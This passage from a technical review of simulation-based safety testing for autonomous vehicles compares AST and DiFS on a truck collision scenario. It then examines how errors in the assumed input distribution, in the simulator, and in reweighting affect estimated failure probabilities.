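AST's noise must have been unusually large, because differences in run length cannot explain its total log-density of −2,870. The totals for AST and DiFS stop at the collision, while those for plain runs cover the whole simulation. Every step has a negative log-density under the assumed noise, so a longer run usually has a lower total. But if complete plain runs score about the same as the DiFS collisions, even a full-length run with ordinary noise would score far above −2,870.

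The penalty for safe runs was large enough that the highest-scoring run would still be a collision. It was 5,000 plus 1,000 times the closest distance to another vehicle, so no safe run could score above −5,000. A typical DiFS collision would have scored about −1,491 under AST's reward, which is better than AST's average collision, so AST's search had not found the optimum.

In a tuning experiment, the team trained AST for 300 runs at a time, changing one setting from its default each time. The table shows some of the results. The fixed penalty is the part of the penalty that does not depend on distance, and the buffer is the number of past runs kept for training.

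| Setting | Share with a collision | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| All defaults (fixed penalty 10,000) | 96% | −5,360 |
| Fixed penalty 5,000 (used in the main test) | 55% | −3,951 |
| Fixed penalty 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| Fixed penalty 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| Distance weight 100 instead of 1,000 | 93% | −7,340 |
| Buffer 10,000 (used in the main test) | 98% | −3,861 |
| Buffer 1,000,000 | 98% | −3,182 |
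| Learning rate 0.001 instead of 0.0003 | 3% | −1,186 |

Lower fixed penalties generally produced more probable noise, possibly because a large penalty pushes the search well inside the failure region. In the main test, 5.4% of runs were still safe, which lowered the searcher's average score by at least 270 points per run.

The main test did not use the settings that gave the most probable failures. A fixed penalty of 1,000 had produced more collisions and more probable noise than one of 5,000, and the larger buffer had done better than the one the team chose. But each comparison seems to rest on a single short training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Even with a fixed penalty of 500 or 1,000, the average was well below that of DiFS, so the penalty does not fully explain the gap.

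Short training probably matters more. AST's average was −4,506 during training and −2,870 afterwards, although the first figure includes early runs, before the policy had learned much. In the earlier crosswalk tests, the network took around a million simulator steps. A thousand runs may be enough to learn how to cause a collision but not to remove the noise that doesn't contribute to it. In the tuning run with a learning rate of 0.001, AST's log-probability was higher than that of DiFS, but only 3% of the runs ended in a collision. We would expect this if the network had learned to keep the noise small but had learned very little about causing collisions.

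The choice of algorithm could also contribute. Warner and colleagues used soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus makes irrelevant noise larger than normal if its weight is above 1. They do not report the weight. Tree search over seeds avoids this problem because it draws every disturbance from the original distribution. This may be why AST's failures in the flight planning test were more likely than the plain ones.

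Warner and colleagues have a different explanation for part of the unnecessary noise. To cause a collision, the noise has to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, but AST first shifted it to the right. They attribute this to AST trying to maximise its log-probability and reward, and call it a known weakness of reinforcement learning. But zero is the most likely value under the assumed noise distribution, so an unnecessary shift in either direction lowers the log-probability. Unless the shift to the right helps to cause the collision, a better-trained searcher would drop it. The team could check whether it helps by setting that part of the noise to zero and rerunning the simulation.

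The result is therefore better evidence of incomplete optimisation than of a flaw in AST's objective. It also means a tester cannot assume that AST has found the most likely collision. One remedy would be to start from a DiFS collision and improve it with the backward algorithm.

### Which collisions the planner could have avoided

DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses in its 300 evaluation runs. Warner and colleagues worked out how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each collision. In four cases the required deceleration exceeded the truck's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, so they judged these collisions unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner.

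The braking limit is a lenient test for the planner. When a truck closes in on a vehicle ahead, the braking it needs rises steeply just before impact, even if gentle braking a few seconds earlier would have been enough. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision, but the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. Some of the four collisions may therefore have been avoidable with an earlier response.

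Warner and colleagues conclude that DiFS finds more diverse failures than AST, but nine collisions are a small sample, and they analysed patterns only in AST's failures. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the main ways in which a set of sequences differ, to 300 AST collisions. They then sorted the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure." Each eigenfailure caused a collision in every scenario they tried.

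The noise across the road followed nearly the same pattern in all the collisions. The noise along the road varied much more, and its first three components explained only 40% of the variation. Warner and colleagues infer that noise along the road has the greater effect on the outcome. The opposite is at least as plausible, since noise that does not affect the outcome can vary from one failure to the next. It also fits their observation that a shift to the left is necessary. They could test this by removing the noise in one direction at a time.

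The clusters describe what one trained policy does, so their sizes do not measure how common each kind of failure would be on the road. The eigenfailures may be closer to the mode than the individual runs are, because combining many sequences cancels much of their random noise. Warner and colleagues do not report the eigenfailures' log-probabilities, which would show whether they are.

The collision rates of 94.6% and 3.1% also give no estimate of μ, because they describe the two proposals rather than the truck. Importance weights could in principle turn the AST runs into an estimate, but AST's collisions are so unlikely under the assumed noise that the result would be practically zero. DiFS does not supply the densities these weights require. Plain sampling remains an option. At the speed of the 2,000 runs, a million runs would take one machine about a year and a half and cost roughly $16,000.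 If none ended in a collision, the upper bound on μ for this scenario would fall from 0.15% to 0.0003%.

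## Where the original input distribution comes from and what its errors do

Even a million runs of the truck without a collision would bound its collision probability only for the position errors that Warner and colleagues assumed. Every estimate of the failure probability μ depends on an assumed input distribution p(x). Since p(x | F) = 1{x ∈ F} p(x)/μ, an error in p(x) can change both μ and the relative probabilities of different failures, and running more simulations does not reduce that error.

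### Assumed, recorded and specified distributions

The simplest source of p(x) is an expert's judgement. For the T-junction, Corso and colleagues wrote that real driving data should determine how often other drivers do something unexpected. They had no such data, so they chose round numbers that made larger disturbances rarer. They gave hard braking a probability of 0.001 per step, which at 0.18 seconds per step means each driver brakes hard for no reason about once every three minutes. Real drivers probably do so much less often. If the true rate were ten times lower, a crash that needs one such disturbance would be about ten times less likely, and one that needs two about a hundred times less likely.

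A tester can also learn p(x) from recordings. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving software among five other simulated vehicles on a stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in government videos of highway traffic. A separate network learned to distinguish imitated driving from real driving, and the imitators were rewarded when this network classified their driving as real. To get a range of driving styles, the team trained several imitators and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in their last layer. The spread of these weights may reflect differences between training runs as much as differences between drivers.

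O'Kelly and colleagues took only the drivers' behaviour from recorded data and chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds by hand. The proposal distribution they fitted with the cross-entropy method made the other drivers brake hard and change lanes more often, but it also boxed in the test vehicle at the start and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. Their estimates of μ therefore depend partly on starting conditions chosen by hand. They acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if p(x) can be estimated, but argue that the search can still find dangerous situations when p(x) is inaccurate.

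For the truck, Warner and colleagues took p(x) from a specification because measuring real sensor noise is expensive and has to be repeated for each hardware configuration. They used independent normal errors as large as the accuracy requirement allows. The standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Across the road, it starts at 0.2 metres.

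### The effect of 10% more noise

The drifting drone fails if five gusts together push it down by more than 15 metres. If each gust has a standard deviation of σ metres, the formula from Lipkis and Agogino gives

$$\mu = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{15}{\sigma\sqrt5}\right).$$

The original input distribution has σ = 1 and treats gusts as independent. The table shows what happens if σ is slightly wrong or the gusts are correlated.

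| Gusts | Failure probability μ | Compared with the original | Average drop per gust in a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.9 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1/217 | 3.05 m |
| σ = 1, independent | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 3.06 m |
| σ = 1.1 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54 | 3.08 m |
| Correlation 0.05 between every pair | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 46 | 3.08 m |
| Correlation 0.5 between every pair | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 million | 3.18 m |
| The same gust five times | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 137 million | 3.28 m |

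Raising the noise by 10% multiplies μ by 54 but hardly changes the average failing path. To fail, the drone has to lose 15 metres whatever the distribution of the gusts, and when it fails it usually loses only slightly more. Independent gusts rarely combine to produce such a loss, so even a small correlation between them makes failure much more likely.

We can estimate this sensitivity from failures already sampled. Let θ be any parameter of p(x) that does not affect which inputs fail. Differentiating μ, the integral of p(x) over F, gives

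$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\,\middle|\,F\right].$$

For n independent normal disturbances with mean zero and a common standard deviation σ, the derivative of ln μ with respect to ln σ is the average sum of squared disturbances among failures, in units of σ², minus n. For the drone this is 51 − 5 = 46, so a 1% error in σ changes μ by a factor of about 1.6. To know μ to within 10%, a tester would need about 100,000 independent measurements of gusts. At one per second, these would take a little over a day, but they only help if the gusts are normal and independent.

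The probabilities of more common events are much less sensitive to errors in the input distribution. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006), in *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, tested a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Field tests suggested that the other car's acceleration was roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second squared. The time to collision fell below six seconds in 3.6% of cases. If the standard deviation were 10% larger, this would rise to 5.1%.

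### Errors that change which failure is most common

The drone has only one kind of failure. When a system has several kinds, the shape of its failure distribution is reliable only if p(x) has the right balance between different sources of disturbance.

Suppose a system fails if a gust exceeds 5 standard deviations or a sensor error exceeds 5.2 standard deviations. Gusts then cause about three quarters of failures. If the true sensor noise is 10% larger than assumed, sensor errors cause 80% of failures, and an engineer who trusted the original model would have worked on the less common problem. If both kinds of noise are 10% larger, the ratio of gust failures to sensor failures falls only from 2.9 to 2.4.

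AST is less sensitive to an error in the overall amount of noise. If the disturbances are independent and normal with mean zero, multiplying all their standard deviations by the same factor does not change which failure is most likely. But the most likely failure can change if only the sensor noise is wrong, or if the model leaves out correlations.

An engineer looking for bugs can use a failure even when its estimated probability is badly wrong, but needs to know how common each fault is to decide which to repair first.

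### Does the specification limit bound the risk?

Warner and colleagues argue that a real sensor that meets the accuracy requirement has errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. This assumes that failures become more likely as noise grows. The assumption holds if every error sequence that causes a failure still causes one when scaled up, but this may not be true of driving software. For example, a program that discards erratic position reports but accepts a slow drift could be safer with an obviously noisy sensor.

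Even if more noise always means more risk, a limit on the error at each moment does not limit how long the error lasts. Suppose the truck collides when the position error, averaged over 25 steps, exceeds the specified standard deviation. If the errors are independent and have that standard deviation, their average has a standard deviation one fifth as large, and the probability of a collision is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If a better sensor halves the standard deviation of the error but the error stays the same throughout a run, the probability is 2.3%, about 80,000 times higher.

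The failures found in simulation suggest that persistent errors are a concern. The truck collided only when the noise shifted the other vehicle to the left. Delecki and colleagues found that the two main patterns of disturbance in their lunar lander failures resembled constant offsets in measured position and orientation, which made the lander drift. A misaligned sensor produces this kind of lasting offset continuously, while independent noise rarely does.

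Occasional large errors can also break the bound. Suppose a sensor gives the exact sideways position in 9,999 reports out of 10,000 and is wrong by 10 metres in the other. Its errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, half the specified minimum of 0.2. But under the assumed normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a 10-metre error would be 50 standard deviations from zero and would effectively never occur.

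The argument therefore holds only for sensors whose errors are independent over time and have tails no heavier than those of the assumed noise. A better specification would also limit the average error over several seconds and the frequency of large errors. The tester could then simulate the most persistent errors the specification allows.

### What road recordings can check

With enough recorded traffic, a tester can compare simulated drivers with real ones. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used data from two University of Michigan projects that recorded ordinary drivers. They sorted highway situations by the speeds and distances of nearby vehicles, then counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres (two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration). In simulation, every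 vehicle draws a manoeuvre from these frequencies once per second.

After 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving, vehicle speeds and the gaps between vehicles closely matched those in the recordings. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary traffic, but crashes depend on much rarer behaviour. The selected data contain 186 million points, recorded ten times per second. If each point describes one car at one moment, they cover about 5,200 hours of driving, or roughly 350,000 miles at a typical highway speed. Feng and colleagues cite an average of one crash per 479,000 highway miles for US drivers, so the recordings may not contain a crash.

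The model also leaves out some dangerous behaviour. The data cover only dry roads in daylight, and no simulated driver brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. A crash that requires another driver to make an emergency stop therefore has zero probability in the model, however common it is on real roads. Vehicles also choose their manoeuvres independently each second, so no driver stays distracted or aggressive for long. As with independent gusts, the model could greatly underestimate the probability of a dangerous sequence.

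To speed up testing, Feng and colleagues changed the behaviour of at most one nearby vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. They multiplied each manoeuvre's recorded frequency by the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash. This product approximates the numerator of the exact step rule, p(x_t | s)v(s′), with v estimated from standard driver models. They then drew manoeuvres from a mixture of the original distribution and the one obtained by normalising this product.

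This method changed fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres, so only a few steps contributed to each run's importance weight. It needed about 500 times fewer tests than plain simulation for one driving program and 6,000 times fewer for another. For the second program, the weighted crash rates agreed with plain simulation for all five crash types. This agreement supports the sampling method, but it does not test whether the traffic model matches real traffic, because both sets of simulations used the same model.

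Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, simulated urban traffic at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with a recorded rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan from 2016 to 2021. The simulated mix of crash types also resembled Ann Arbor's.

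Comparing crash rates tests rare behaviour better than comparing speeds and gaps, but the close agreement does not show that the model is accurate to 2%. The recorded rate covers a whole state, while the simulation covers one small site with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Many models of driver behaviour could also produce the same overall crash rate. The comparison gives little evidence of how people would behave around driverless cars, a limitation that O'Kelly and colleagues also note in their highway recordings.

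Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in accelerated traffic. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. With a difference this large, Autoware.Universe would still be judged much less safe than a human driver if the traffic model had a moderate error. Comparing two programs whose crash rates differed by 20% would require a far more accurate model.

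The tests also uncovered faults that do not depend on the exact crash rate. In one case, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout while planning a path around an entering vehicle. The developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction program ignored traffic signals.

### The gap between the simulator and the road

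Unlike an inaccurate p(x), an inaccurate simulator changes F, the set of input sequences that lead to failure. It can miss real failures, which creates *false confidence*, or produce failures that would not happen on the road, which are *false alarms*. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use these terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies.

In the drone problem, both kinds of error can have the same effect on μ, because μ depends only on the ratio between the altitude margin and the noise. If the true margin is 13.6 metres instead of 15, μ also rises by a factor of about 54, and better wind data would not reveal the mistake.

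Lambertenghi and colleagues report that failures found in simulation sometimes transfer only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system. Of the 235 studies, 94% included some measurement or validation, but only 61 measured more than one of four aspects: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not establish which differences change the result of a safety test. More realistic camera images, for example, may not make simulated crashes any more likely to happen on the road.

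Track tests can partly check simulation results against a real car's behavior. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the first version of the Mcity work, describes a real car running Autoware on a track among virtual vehicles. The simulator tracked the car's position and sent the virtual traffic to the car's software. The car had several kinds of virtual crash, consistent with the simulation results.

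This agreement is evidence about the car's steering, braking and physical motion, but not about p(x), because the virtual drivers followed the same traffic model as before. It also doesn't cover perception, because the team gave Autoware the true positions of the other vehicles. Liu and colleagues say the track system could include perception by sending the car altered camera images instead.

They also tested a Tesla that used its own sensors to respond to a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases. Even if these cases had been drawn at random from real driving, ten passes would be consistent with a failure probability as high as 26%. Warner and colleagues did not compare the truck simulation with real driving, and they call the gap between the two unexplored.

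### Reusing old runs after revising p(x)

When better data lead to a new distribution p′(x), the tester does not always need new simulations. If the simulator and the system stay the same, every old run still has the same outcome. The new failure probability is

$$\mu' = \mu\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}\,\middle|\,F\right],$$

where the average is over old draws from the failure distribution. With runs from a proposal q(x), the tester replaces the weight p(x)/q(x) by p′(x)/q(x). Gietelink and colleagues used a similar calculation to predict how much an estimate from a new proposal would vary before they drew any runs from it.

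A tester who already has a good sample of failures can reweight it when the noise changes, so Lipkis and Agogino are too pessimistic when they write that such a change invalidates an earlier Monte Carlo analysis. For the drone, a thousand independent failures sampled at σ = 1 give the 54-fold increase at σ = 1.1 with a relative error of about 1.2%. The new estimate of μ also includes the error in the original one. Reweighting works well here because the failures under the two distributions are so similar.

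Reweighting the old failures works less well when there are many irrelevant disturbances. If the standard deviations of 299 other normally distributed disturbances also rose by 10%, reweighting would need about 850 times as many samples. If the standard deviation of normal noise rises by more than 41%, the weights have infinite variance even in one dimension. In these cases, a tester can restart RL-MCMC from the old failures instead.

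Reweighting old runs also cannot add behaviour that the old distribution excluded. If p(x) gave emergency braking zero probability, no old run contains it, and the tester has to simulate it. A change to the simulator requires new runs as well, because some old failures may become safe and some safe runs may become failures. Rerunning only the old failures would miss the safe runs that become failures.
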